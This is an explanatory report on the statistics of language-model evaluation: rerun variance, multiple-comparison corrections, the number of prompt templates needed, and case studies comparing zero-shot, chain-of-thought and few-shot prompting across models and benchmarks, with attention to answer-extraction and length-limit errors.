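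Repeating a run has diminishing returns. In Miller's example with evenly spread question difficulty, a second run reduces the variance of a model's score by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Ten runs of 238 questions provide less information than 2,380 different questions, because the answers to one question resemble each other. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, therefore keeps all the answers to a question together when it resamples the data to estimate uncertainty. Messing advises readers to treat error bars based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

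Always taking the model's most likely token makes a score repeatable, but not necessarily more precise. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Taking the most likely answer removes the variance from random sampling, but it also makes each answer either certainly right or certainly wrong, which increases the variance between questions by the same amount. The standard error is therefore the same as with one randomly sampled answer per question.

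### Correcting for many comparisons

Three strategies make three pairs, and 17 prompts make 136. If an evaluator tests all 136 pairs at the 5% level and the prompts are equally good, about seven pairs will look significant by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict because it multiplies only the smallest p-value by the full number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on.

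In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one false alarm in 19% of the simulations, compared with 4% after a Bonferroni correction. Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after.

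Mandujano Reyes recommends first running one overall test for any differences, and testing pairs only if that test is significant. One option for the overall test is the Friedman test, which ranks the models or strategies within each question or other unit and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.

### Fourteen models judging syllogisms

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (December 2025) tested 14 models with four strategies: zero-shot, one-shot, few-shot with four examples, and zero-shot CoT. Average accuracy was 82.7% with zero-shot prompts and 79.1% with few-shot prompts. The paper reports several tests of whether strategy matters, and their results range from overwhelming evidence that it does to no evidence.

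| Test | What it compares | p-value | After Holm correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar | 6,720 pairs of marks, zero-shot and few-shot | below 0.0001 | not reported |
| Paired t-test | 42 pairs of accuracies, zero-shot and few-shot | 0.0165 | 0.0495 |
| Wilcoxon | Ranks of the differences in accuracy, zero-shot and few-shot | 0.0195 | 0.0584 |
| Friedman | Ranks of all four strategies | 0.356 | not needed |

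Much of the disagreement comes from what each test counts as a separate observation. McNemar's test treats the 6,720 pairs of marks as independent, but they come from only 40 basic syllogisms, each in four versions that 14 models judged at three levels of randomness. If the few-shot examples make one basic syllogism confusing, it can cause up to 168 losses. The test counts these losses as independent evidence, so its p-value is much too small.

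The t-test, which compares the average difference with how much the differences vary, has a milder form of the same problem. Its 42 pairs of accuracies come from 14 models at three levels of randomness, and the level hardly affected accuracy. If each model's three results were identical, there would be only 14 independent observations and the p-value would rise to about 0.18.

The Wilcoxon test gives less weight to a few models with very large drops than the t-test does. Its corrected p-value is just above 0.05 and the t-test's is just below, but the two p-values are practically equal as evidence. The Friedman test checks more broadly whether any of the four strategies tends to rank higher or lower than the others. It ignores the size of the gaps, and three of the four strategies had almost the same accuracy, so it could easily miss a drop that occurs only under few-shot prompts.

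McNemar's test measures only the imbalance between gains and losses, not how many results changed. Few-shot prompting does change which problems the models solve, but the study is wrong to interpret the McNemar result as evidence of this. Out of 6,720 cases, only zero-shot got 786 right and only few-shot got 546 right. The difference of 240 is the same 3.6-point drop that the t-test examines. If each strategy alone had solved 666 cases, just as many results would have changed, but the test would have found no difference. For zero-shot and CoT, the counts were 389 and 374, which the study labels "No redistribution", although 11% of the results changed.

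The few-shot prompt did worse on average with these models and syllogisms, but the evidence that it would do worse for other models is weak. The study also used only one set of four examples, so a different set might have given a different result.

### Seventeen prompts for thermodynamics

*From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 33 undergraduate thermodynamics questions with 17 prompts, three times each. The prompts included plain instructions, several forms of chain-of-thought, requests to eliminate wrong options, and emotional appeals. Average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Plain instructions did about as well as several of the elaborate reasoning prompts, while elimination prompts did poorly.

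Geißler and colleagues measured how far individual runs strayed from the average for their prompt. The standard deviation was 0.05, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 for an average of three runs. They conclude that the prompts really differ, because the range of 0.18 is much larger than that error.

However, the range of 17 averages is bound to be larger than the error of a single average. If all 17 prompts were equally good, the expected range would be 3.59 × 0.029, or about 0.10. The standard deviation of 0.05 may also be slightly too low, because an average of only three runs lies closer to those runs than the true accuracy does. If Geißler and colleagues did not adjust for this, the standard deviation is about 0.06 and the expected range 0.13. The observed range of 0.18 is still larger, so some of the prompts probably differ, but the evidence is weaker than the comparison with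 0.03 suggests. Prompts next to each other in the ranking are too close to tell apart.

The measured scatter also comes only from repeated runs on the same questions. A range of 0.18 is six questions out of 33, and different prompts could do better on a new set of thermodynamics questions.

### How many templates to test

Each template gives a slightly different accuracy, so an evaluator who wants a model's typical accuracy has to average over several. If the accuracies of the templates have a standard deviation of s points, the average of n randomly chosen templates has a standard error of s/√n. To have a 90% chance of being within 1 point of the average over all templates, the evaluator needs about

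> n = (1.645 × s)²

That is 11 templates if s is 2 points and 68 if s is 5 points. The calculation assumes enough questions to measure each template accurately.

The evaluator doesn't know s in advance. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many prompt variants are needed by testing a relatively cheap model on 100 random variants of the prompts. It then draws smaller samples from the 100 to find the smallest size that nearly always gives an average within 1 point of the full result. The number depended on both the model and the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B needed more variants than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so the small model gave a safe upper estimate for the large one.

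Adding questions can't replace adding templates. Messing shows this using LLM judges that compared chatbot replies. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on a single judge and prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because more data narrowed each interval around a result specific to that judge and prompt.

The choice of templates can also decide the result. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across Messing's four MMLU templates. Messing excluded a fifth template that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Without that instruction, many replies hit the length limit before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance in the average score from 2.7% to 70%.

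### Estimating 100 templates from a few answers

Testing 100 templates on every question is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, a method that tests a small share of the combinations of template and question and predicts the rest. Its simplest version uses the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

> probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

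Here θ measures how good the template is and β how hard the question is. A template with θ = 0.5 has an 82% chance of success on an easy question with β = −1 and a 38% chance on a harder one with β = 1. PromptEval works in four steps:

1. It chooses combinations so that every template, and every question, appears about equally often.
2. It finds the values of θ and β that best fit the observed marks.
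3. It estimates each template's accuracy from the observed marks and the predicted probabilities for the questions that the template has not been tried on.
4. It sorts the estimated accuracies to obtain quantiles. The median describes a typical template, the 5% quantile a poor one, and the 95% quantile one that an expert might write.

A more advanced version estimates θ from features of the template, such as its punctuation or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its text). Results for one template then help predict results for similar templates.

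Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 15 open models with 100 templates for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. A full test of one subject takes roughly 25,000 answers. Their smallest budget was 200 answers, or two per template. That was often enough to estimate the median well when the method used template features, but estimating the extremes took more answers. The researchers report accurate quantiles on MMLU from as many answers as it takes to test two templates in full.

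They also applied the method to 100 templates for an LLM judge, using about 2% of the possible verdicts. For one of the judged models, averaging each template's observed verdicts gave quantiles that were off by 6.6 percentage points on average. The average error was 3.1 points with the Rasch model and 1.3 with embeddings.

For most models, accuracy within an MMLU subject had a range of about 10 points across the 100 templates. Chance could account for much of that range, because among 100 templates some will score unusually high or low by luck. A subject has about 250 questions on average. If any two templates led to different marks on 10% of them, the expected range would be about 7 points even if all the templates were equally accurate in the long run.

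The Rasch model assumes that a better template raises the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Sadrieh's results suggest otherwise, since more than half of the variation on a typical question came from different templates suiting different questions. These differences partly cancel out in a template's average, but they make PromptEval a poor guide to which individual answers will flip. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, adds a term to the same model to allow for such interactions between templates and questions.

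*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) describes a newer estimator that needs only the number of right answers for each template. It assumes that the templates' true accuracies follow a smooth distribution, built from one to four Beta curves (flexible curves between 0 and 1), and finds the distribution that best fits the counts. A template tried on only three questions can score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the observed scores are much more spread out than the true accuracies. The estimator allows for this extra spread, which makes it useful when data are scarce.

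With 300 answers per MMLU subject, the newer method had an average error of 3.68 points, compared with 8.53 for PromptEval without template features. PromptEval with those features was still more accurate than the newer method on BIG-Bench Hard, and on MMLU when more answers were available. The newer method also does not account for some questions being harder than others.

### Three strategies are not a random sample

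These methods estimate how accuracy varies over a large pool of templates. Zero-shot, one-shot and CoT are a fixed set that the tester chose, so the average or median of their three accuracies doesn't describe a typical prompt, and the formula for n doesn't apply to them. A paired test can still show whether these three prompts differ in accuracy.

An evaluator needs several templates per strategy to draw conclusions about the strategies themselves. Suppose template accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points within each strategy. With one template per strategy, the gap between two strategies has a standard error of 2.8 points from the choice of templates alone, however many questions the test contains. With six templates per strategy, the standard error falls to 1.2 points. PromptEval or the newer estimator could reduce the number of evaluations those extra templates require if the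 evaluator applied it to each strategy separately.

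## Seven open models under three prompting strategies

Manik and Wang gave seven open models the same questions under zero-shot, CoT and few-shot CoT prompts. Changing the strategy made a large difference for some models and almost none for others. But several of the largest differences seem to come from formatting rules in the prompts or from the program that read the answers.

Three of the models belong to Google's Gemma 4 family, two to Alibaba's Qwen3 and two to Microsoft's Phi-4. The smallest has 3.8 billion parameters and the largest 30.5 billion. Two of the benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, are multiple-choice. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses a true statement over a common misconception. The other two, GSM8K and MATH, require the model to produce the answer itself.

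MATH grades its competition problems from level 1 to level 5. The researchers used all 238 problems from the three easiest levels of a 500-problem test set, and 238 questions from each of the other three benchmarks. Seven models, four benchmarks and three strategies make 84 conditions of 238 questions each, or 19,992 answers. The researchers also ran the other three benchmarks with 500 questions each. Both samples came from a shuffle with the same random seed, so they probably overlap, and the larger one is only a partly independent check.

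### What the prompts asked for

The zero-shot template was the question followed by "Answer:". The CoT template replaced "Answer:" with "Let's think step by step." The few-shot CoT template kept that sentence and added three or four worked examples before the question.

A program then added rules that varied by benchmark but were the same for every strategy. For GSM8K and MATH, the rules required the model to reason in at most four short steps and put its answer on a marked final line. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they required a single capital letter with no explanation.

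These rules make the strategies less distinct, because even the zero-shot prompt asked for reasoning on GSM8K and MATH. Adding "Let's think step by step" therefore made little difference on GSM8K, where no model's accuracy changed by more than 3.4 percentage points between zero-shot and CoT. Gemma-4-26B-A4B got only three fewer problems right with CoT. Its large drop came when the prompt also included solved examples.

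On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the CoT prompt instructed the model to think step by step but not to write any explanation. The few-shot CoT prompt was even more contradictory because its examples contained explanations. The study is therefore better evidence about adding solved examples than about asking for reasoning.

### Weighted scores

Manik and Wang combined the four accuracies into one score for each configuration (one model with one strategy):

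> weighted score = 0.4 × GSM8K + 0.3 × MATH + 0.2 × ARC-Challenge + 0.1 × TruthfulQA

For Gemma-4-26B-A4B with the zero-shot prompt, this is 0.4 × 0.794 + 0.3 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 0.945 + 0.1 × 0.618, or 0.776. The table shows each model's best score in bold.

| Model | Zero-shot | CoT | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | **0.776** | 0.724 | 0.699 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.751 | 0.742 | **0.758** |
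| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.666 | 0.653 | **0.688** |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.584 | 0.567 | **0.624** |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.481 | 0.474 | **0.638** |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 0.203 | 0.205 | **0.302** |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | **0.098** | 0.072 | 0.074 |

Few-shot CoT was the best strategy for five of the seven models, but the highest score overall came from a zero-shot prompt. CoT without examples was never the best. The gap between the best and worst strategies was less than 2 points for Gemma-4-E4B, 7.7 points for Gemma-4-26B-A4B and 16.4 points for Qwen3-8B.

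The weights give mathematics 70% of the score, and a team with other needs might choose differently. With equal weights, Gemma-4-26B-A4B zero-shot and Gemma-4-E4B few-shot CoT tie, each with 726 right answers out of 952. Under the original weights, these two configurations scored 0.765 and 0.749 on the larger samples, nearly the same as on the smaller ones.

### Solved examples helped some models and hurt others

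The next table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost when the prompt changed from zero-shot to few-shot CoT.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −11.3 | −12.2 | −0.8 | +6.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −3.8 | +6.3 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | +1.7 | +7.1 | −4.2 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +2.5 | +2.9 | +7.1 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.9 | +42.0 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
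| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | +13.4 | +13.9 | +1.7 | −0.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | −2.1 | −0.8 | −2.5 | −8.8 |

Qwen3-8B with few-shot CoT had the highest GSM8K accuracy of any configuration, 0.819. It answered only three more questions correctly than Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same strategy, and only seven more than Qwen3-8B with zero-shot prompting. In the 500-question sample, Qwen3-8B again did better with few-shot CoT (81.2%) than with zero-shot prompting (77.0%).

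Qwen3-8B's gain on MATH, from 21.8% to 63.9%, is far too large to be chance. The examples are too simple to have taught the model much mathematics, since they ask for 7 + 8, 3 squared, and the value of x when x + 2 = 5. But they do show the answer on a marked final line. Most likely, Qwen3-8B could already solve many of the problems, and the examples led it to write its answers in a form the scoring program could read.

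The same kind of examples made Gemma-4-26B-A4B worse at mathematics. The drop on GSM8K was nearly as large with 500 questions, from 78.0% to 68.4%. The model's average reply time also rose, from 8.9 to 14.3 seconds on GSM8K and from 14.1 to 23.5 seconds on MATH. Longer replies are more likely to reach the length limit before the final line, so the limit may have cut short some of the solutions that lost marks.

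### What the rank correlations mean

The models ranked in a similar order by weighted score under all three strategies. Spearman's coefficient was 0.96 between zero-shot and CoT and between CoT and few-shot CoT, and 0.93 between zero-shot and few-shot CoT. With seven models, 0.96 means one pair of adjacent models swapped places, and 0.93 means two pairs did.

The swaps were between the two leading Gemma models and between the two Qwen models. All three prompts would lead to the same choice of model family, but not the same top model, because Gemma-4-26B-A4B came first only with the zero-shot prompt.

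The rank correlations are high partly because the model families' scores are so far apart. Qwen3-8B gained more than 15 points from zero-shot to few-shot CoT but moved up only one place. Rankings on a single benchmark can be much less stable. On GSM8K, Gemma-4-26B-A4B fell from first place with the zero-shot prompt to fifth with few-shot CoT, and the correlation between those two rankings is only about 0.58.

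### When the right answer was always A

In the first version of the TruthfulQA data, the right answer was option A for all 500 questions, so a program that always printed "A" would have scored 100%. Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 99.6% and 100% on the 238-question set and appeared to be the most truthful model in the study.

Manik and Wang reran the test with the options shuffled, which lowered the score for always answering A to 23.8%. They also changed the prompt and the answer extractor to allow letters after E, and limited replies to 256 tokens. Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy fell to between 0.8% and 9.7%, well below chance. The new extractor found no answer in about 90% to 98% of the model's replies, and those replies counted as wrong.

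The original extractor had probably picked up an "A" from the model's reasoning. The ARC-Challenge results fit this explanation. The extractor found a letter in every Phi-4-Reasoning reply, but only 28% to 30% of the letters were right, little better than guessing among four options.

Unreadable answers also distort the corrected comparison between strategies. Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 47.1% with CoT and 71.4% with few-shot CoT. This 24-point gap is mainly due to unreadable answers, since the extractor found no answer in 43% of the CoT replies and 4% of the few-shot CoT replies. Among the readable replies, 83% were right with CoT and 75% with few-shot CoT. CoT wasn't necessarily better, though, because its readable replies may have been to easier questions.

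The faulty data had also made the rankings look less stable. Before the correction, the coefficient between zero-shot and few-shot CoT was only 0.68. Near-perfect TruthfulQA results had put Qwen3-8B above two of the Gemma models with few-shot CoT, but not with the zero-shot prompt. The correction lowered Qwen3-8B's few-shot CoT score by 8 points and put all three Gemma models back ahead of it. This one fault accounted for most of the apparent reordering, even though TruthfulQA has only a tenth of the weight.

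The corrected rankings may look too stable. The new extractor found no answer in 79% to 92% of the Qwen models' TruthfulQA replies, depending on the model and strategy, and a failure that lowers a model's score under every prompt keeps its rank steady.

### Replies that ran out of room

Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 0.8% and 4.2% on GSM8K. Under each strategy, more than 95% of its replies contained no answer that the program could read. Across all three strategies, only 20 of its 714 replies had a readable answer, and 17 of those were right. The low scores are therefore very weak evidence about the model's arithmetic.

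The timings suggest that the length limit cut off most of these replies. Phi-4-Reasoning took about 4.85 seconds on an ARC-Challenge question, 9.7 on GSM8K and 19.3 on MATH, under every prompting strategy. The limit on reply length also doubled from each benchmark to the next, and the times would be unlikely to match it so closely if the model were finishing its replies. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, a guide for developers, warns that reasoning models write longer outputs and are more prone to repetitive loops, so evaluators need to handle such limits with care.

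The limit may have affected other models too. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a thinking mode in which the models reason before they reply, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives separate results for thinking and non-thinking modes. Manik and Wang do not state which mode they used. Qwen3-8B took 4.9 seconds to answer an ARC-Challenge question when the prompt asked for one letter, enough time to generate about 240 tokens at its usual speed. Gemma-4-E4B took 0.15 seconds with the zero-shot prompt. Qwen3-8B was evidently writing far more than a letter, and it may often have reached the limit before giving its answer.

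Teams planning to use the same length limit and answer extractor would still have good reason to reject Phi-4-Reasoning, but those that could raise the limit would need to test the model again.

### The cost of the one-letter rule

Manik and Wang ran a separate test on 500 ARC-Challenge questions to find out how much the one-letter rule affected the results. They replaced it with a rule like the one for GSM8K and MATH, which allowed up to four short steps and required the letter on a marked final line. They report that accuracy with the CoT prompt rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. The size of the gain is approximate, because the seven models averaged only 52.9% with the one-letter rule and the same prompt in the main 500-question test.

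A gain of about 31 points is much larger than the largest difference between strategies on ARC-Challenge in the 238-question test, which was 18.5 points, for Qwen3-8B. Most of the gain probably came from Qwen or Phi models, which scored between 25% and 37% with the one-letter rule and the CoT prompt in the main 500-question test. The Gemma models had little room to improve because they already scored between 77% and 88% under the same conditions.

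The new rule let the models write out their reasoning and also made their answers easier to find. Reading the original replies by hand would help separate the effects of these two changes.

### Time and memory

The prompting strategy affected how long a model took to answer but not how much memory it needed. The researchers ran each model at 16-bit precision on an Nvidia H100 GPU, one question at a time, so the figures would differ on other hardware or with many users at once.

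| Model | Peak memory (GB) | Seconds per GSM8K question: zero-shot | CoT | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 48.1 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 14.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.6 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 7.1 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 27.3 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 9.7 |

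For most of the models, solved examples added little or no time on GSM8K. The examples were short, and a model processes a prompt much faster than it generates a reply. Gemma-4-26B-A4B was the exception. It took 60% longer with few-shot CoT than with the zero-shot prompt and got fewer answers right.

The two mixture-of-experts models, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, use fewer than 4 billion parameters for each token, but all their parameters have to be in memory. They needed the most memory, and Qwen3-30B-A3B was also the slowest model on every benchmark. Averaged over all four benchmarks, Gemma-4-26B-A4B took 7.4 seconds per question with its best strategy, compared with 3.8 seconds for Gemma-4-E4B. A team choosing between these two Gemma models has to decide whether the larger one's slightly higher score is worth the extra time and memory.

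### Which differences are reliable

Manik and Wang used paired permutation tests with Holm's correction to compare the leading configurations. Gemma-4-26B-A4B with the zero-shot prompt was 1.8 points ahead of Gemma-4-E4B with few-shot CoT, but the difference was not significant (corrected p = 0.85). Its leads over Gemma-4-E4B's other two configurations were not significant either, nor were the differences among Gemma-4-E4B's three strategies.

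The 5.3-point gap between zero-shot and CoT for Gemma-4-26B-A4B was significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.0003. But about 2.1 of those points came from TruthfulQA, where the share of unreadable replies rose from 28% with the zero-shot prompt to 51% with CoT. The significance test can't distinguish worse answers from answers the program failed to read.

Each strategy used only one template. That hardly matters for a 42-point gain, but wording alone could account for many of the gaps of two or three points. The few-shot results also depend on a single set of very easy examples for each benchmark. Examples closer in difficulty to the test questions might have helped Gemma-4-26B-A4B, or lengthened its replies even more.

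## How much accuracy varies in other models and tasks

In Manik and Wang's tests, the accuracy gap between a model's best and worst strategies ranged from less than 2 points to more than 16. The range across other studies is even wider. On Brazilian university entrance exams, no model's accuracy varied by more than 1.6 points between strategies. On elementary science questions, one model lost more than 50 points when prompted to think step by step. The studies used different models and tasks. They also read the answers in different ways, which seems to account for some of the most extreme results.

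### Brazilian entrance exams

*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) gave 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five entrance exams. Each model answered every question once with a zero-shot prompt, once with a role-play prompt and once with a CoT prompt. For most models, the three accuracies were within 1 point of each other. The range was largest for Claude 3 Opus, at 1.6 points, and was 0.1 points for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

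Chance could produce most of these differences. If two equally good strategies received different marks on 10% of the questions, the difference in their accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points.

The reply format may also have kept the ranges small. Every prompt required an answer in JSON, with fields for the chosen option, the model's confidence, the difficulty of the question and the type of thinking it called for, but none for reasoning. If a model without built-in reasoning went straight to the JSON under the CoT prompt, it would have answered much as it did under the zero-shot prompt.

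Overall accuracy can also hide a larger effect in one subject. Mathematics made up 17% of the questions, so a gain of 9 points there would raise overall accuracy by only 1.5 points.

### Hospital referrals

Strategy mattered far more for some models in a medical task. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 22 language models chose the right hospital department from a patient's conversation with an AI doctor. The test had 612 conversations and 35 departments, and the researchers ran each prompt five times.

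| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | CoT | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.6% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 78.8% | 79.9% | 80.2% | 1.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81.7% | 81.7% | 76.3% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.1% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 10.8 |
| Apollo, a medical model | 66.2% | 54.6% | 64.1% | 11.6 |

Liu and colleagues also list a strategy called majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers. The table leaves it out because it isn't a way of writing the prompt.

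Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop in accuracy under CoT is larger than its run-to-run variation. The 95% interval is 72.9% to 82.1% for the zero-shot prompt and 61.9% to 71.4% for CoT. DeepSeek-V3's intervals extend less than a point either side, so Claude's accuracy also varied much more when the prompt stayed the same. The study does not show why CoT lowered Claude's accuracy. The model may have reasoned its way to a worse choice, or it may have discussed several departments in a way that was harder to score.

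Some of the printed figures may be unreliable. The widest range, 22.7 points for Yi-1.5-Chat, comes from a row whose stated average doesn't match its entries. The zero-shot result for o1 is identical to GPT-5's, including the interval, and DeepSeek-R1's is identical to DeepSeek-V3's. The matches may be coincidences, but differences of about a point between these models mean little.

### Swings of 50 points on elementary science

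The largest changes in accuracy come from a study of role prompts. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that call the model an expert, such as a mathematician, with ordinary zero-shot and CoT prompts. The two ordinary prompts differed only in the sentence "Let's think step by step", so comparing them isolates the effect of strategy. The study tested 20 non-reasoning models, 15 open and five from OpenAI, on seven benchmarks.

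| Model | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, CoT | OpenBookQA, zero-shot | OpenBookQA, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.8% | 87.0% | 79.4% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 89.1% | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 80.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.2% | 85.2% | 85.4% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.6% | 62.6% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.6% | 73.6% | 30.2% | 58.6% |

Across all 20 models, accuracy rose or fell by a median of 1.0 point on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and 8.2 points on OpenBookQA's science questions.

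When Gemma 3 12B reasons step by step, its lower score on elementary science is more likely to come from the scoring program than from a loss of knowledge. The program searched for the first part of the reply that matched the expected form, which for multiple-choice questions was a capital letter from A to E. In a long reply, that letter could be the first word of a sentence, or an option that the model mentions and then rejects. The program also searched for phrases such as "The answer is", which may have appeared more often in arithmetic replies.

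Gemma 3 12B's other results support the same conclusion. With the zero-shot prompt, it scored 20.9% on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options, which is about what guessing would give. Yet it solved 86% of the GSM8K problems, and its AQuA-RAT score rose to 67.3% when Khan and colleagues added an expert role to the CoT prompt. The new wording probably affected the form of the replies more than the model's ability to do the algebra. When Hua and colleagues replaced the scorer in their own tests, a comparable spread for Gemma-2-9B almost vanished. Nobody has rescored the Gemma 3 12B replies, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

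### Quantum programming

Running a program is a stricter and less ambiguous way to score a reply. In *Qiskit QuantumKatas*, Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026) asked 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to write code for 350 quantum-computing tasks and ran each program against tests. They used seven prompts, once each.

| Prompt | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, detailed instructions | 50.8% |
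| Zero-shot, minimal instructions | 54.0% |
| Zero-shot, default instructions | 55.4% |
| One example | 56.7% |
| Three examples | 57.1% |
| Five examples | 57.8% |
| CoT | 56.3% |

Accuracy differs by 4.6 points across the three zero-shot prompts, while going from the default zero-shot prompt to five examples adds 2.4 points. On average, then, the wording of the instructions mattered more than the strategy.

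CoT is in the middle of the table, but its effect varied widely between models. It was the best of the seven prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which passed between 10 and 14 more tasks with it than with their next-best prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 78.0% of the tasks with five examples and 66.9% with CoT, a loss of 39 tasks. A loss that large would be statistically significant in a paired test, no matter how many other results changed between the two prompts.

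Cruz-Benito and Faro overstate the harm when they describe CoT as degrading performance for the other 13 models, because they compare it with whichever of the six other prompts worked best for each model. By the same standard, the five-example prompt would count as degrading performance for nine models, although it had the highest average. If all seven prompts were equally good, each would be the best for two or three of the 16 models by chance, and CoT was the best for three. The results are strong evidence that CoT hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6, but much weaker evidence of a general split between models that benefit from CoT and models that don't.

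Some of the losses came from errors in moving from reasoning to code. CoT produced 245 undefined-name errors, compared with 61 for the five-example prompt, probably because models introduced variables in their written reasoning and then did not define them in the program. Syntax errors rose from 61 with the five-example prompt to 98 with CoT. Each prompt produced 5,600 programs, so these 221 extra errors lowered CoT's average by at most 3.9 points. Without them, CoT might have had the highest average, though some of the programs would surely have failed for other reasons.

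### Recommending software libraries

*LibRec* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on a different programming problem, in which the model suggests ten replacements for a software library. One measure is how often the suggestions include the library that developers actually chose. On 578 test cases, one-shot prompts worked best for six models and CoT for three: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-Plus.

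The differences may be small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right library in 80.3% of cases with CoT and 79.2% with the study's standard prompt, a difference of about six cases. The models' output was also partly random, so another run could easily have changed which prompt scored highest in some comparisons.

The "one-shot" label is doubtful too. For GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, Han and colleagues report the same scores for the one-shot prompt as for their standard prompt, which contains three past migrations retrieved from a database. If the two prompts are the same, the study compares CoT with a prompt that already has several relevant examples.

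### Adding examples without reasoning

Two studies changed only the examples in the prompt. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on six datasets with 200 questions each. The prompts contained either no examples or 100, 200 or 300, far more than most people would write. Average accuracy was 74.5% without examples and 77.8% with 200. Examples helped most on elementary mathematics, where 100 of them raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.5%. They slightly lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 90.0% to 88.5%.

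Choosing relevant examples worked about as well as adding many. When a search program picked the five most similar examples for each question from a pool of 300, the average was 78.3%.

Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best configurations on any dataset they tested. Those configurations were nearly tied, so the result is little evidence about whether examples help at all. On elementary mathematics, the model got 23 more questions right with the five retrieved examples than with none. That gap would be significant under McNemar's test unless well over half the answers had switched between right and wrong, but it is also the largest of many gaps.

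For a newer model, examples made almost no difference. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 had to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Adding three solved examples to the prompt changed its accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, depending on the reasoning effort allowed. Without examples, raising that effort from low to high added 3.5 points.

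### What an average can hide

The ranges so far cover only average accuracy. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, measured changes on individual questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered each of the 198 graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times under each of four zero-shot wordings.

"Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question" gave similar overall results. On one question, however, GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one wording, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other. Differences that large over 100 attempts are not due to chance, even though these questions were chosen as the most extreme of 198.

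The effect of a prompt also depended on the standard of success. Removing a sentence that prescribed the answer format reduced the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini's share by 12.1 points. The share they got right at least 51 times hardly changed. The sentence apparently made the models more consistent on questions they could usually answer, but didn't help with questions they usually got wrong.

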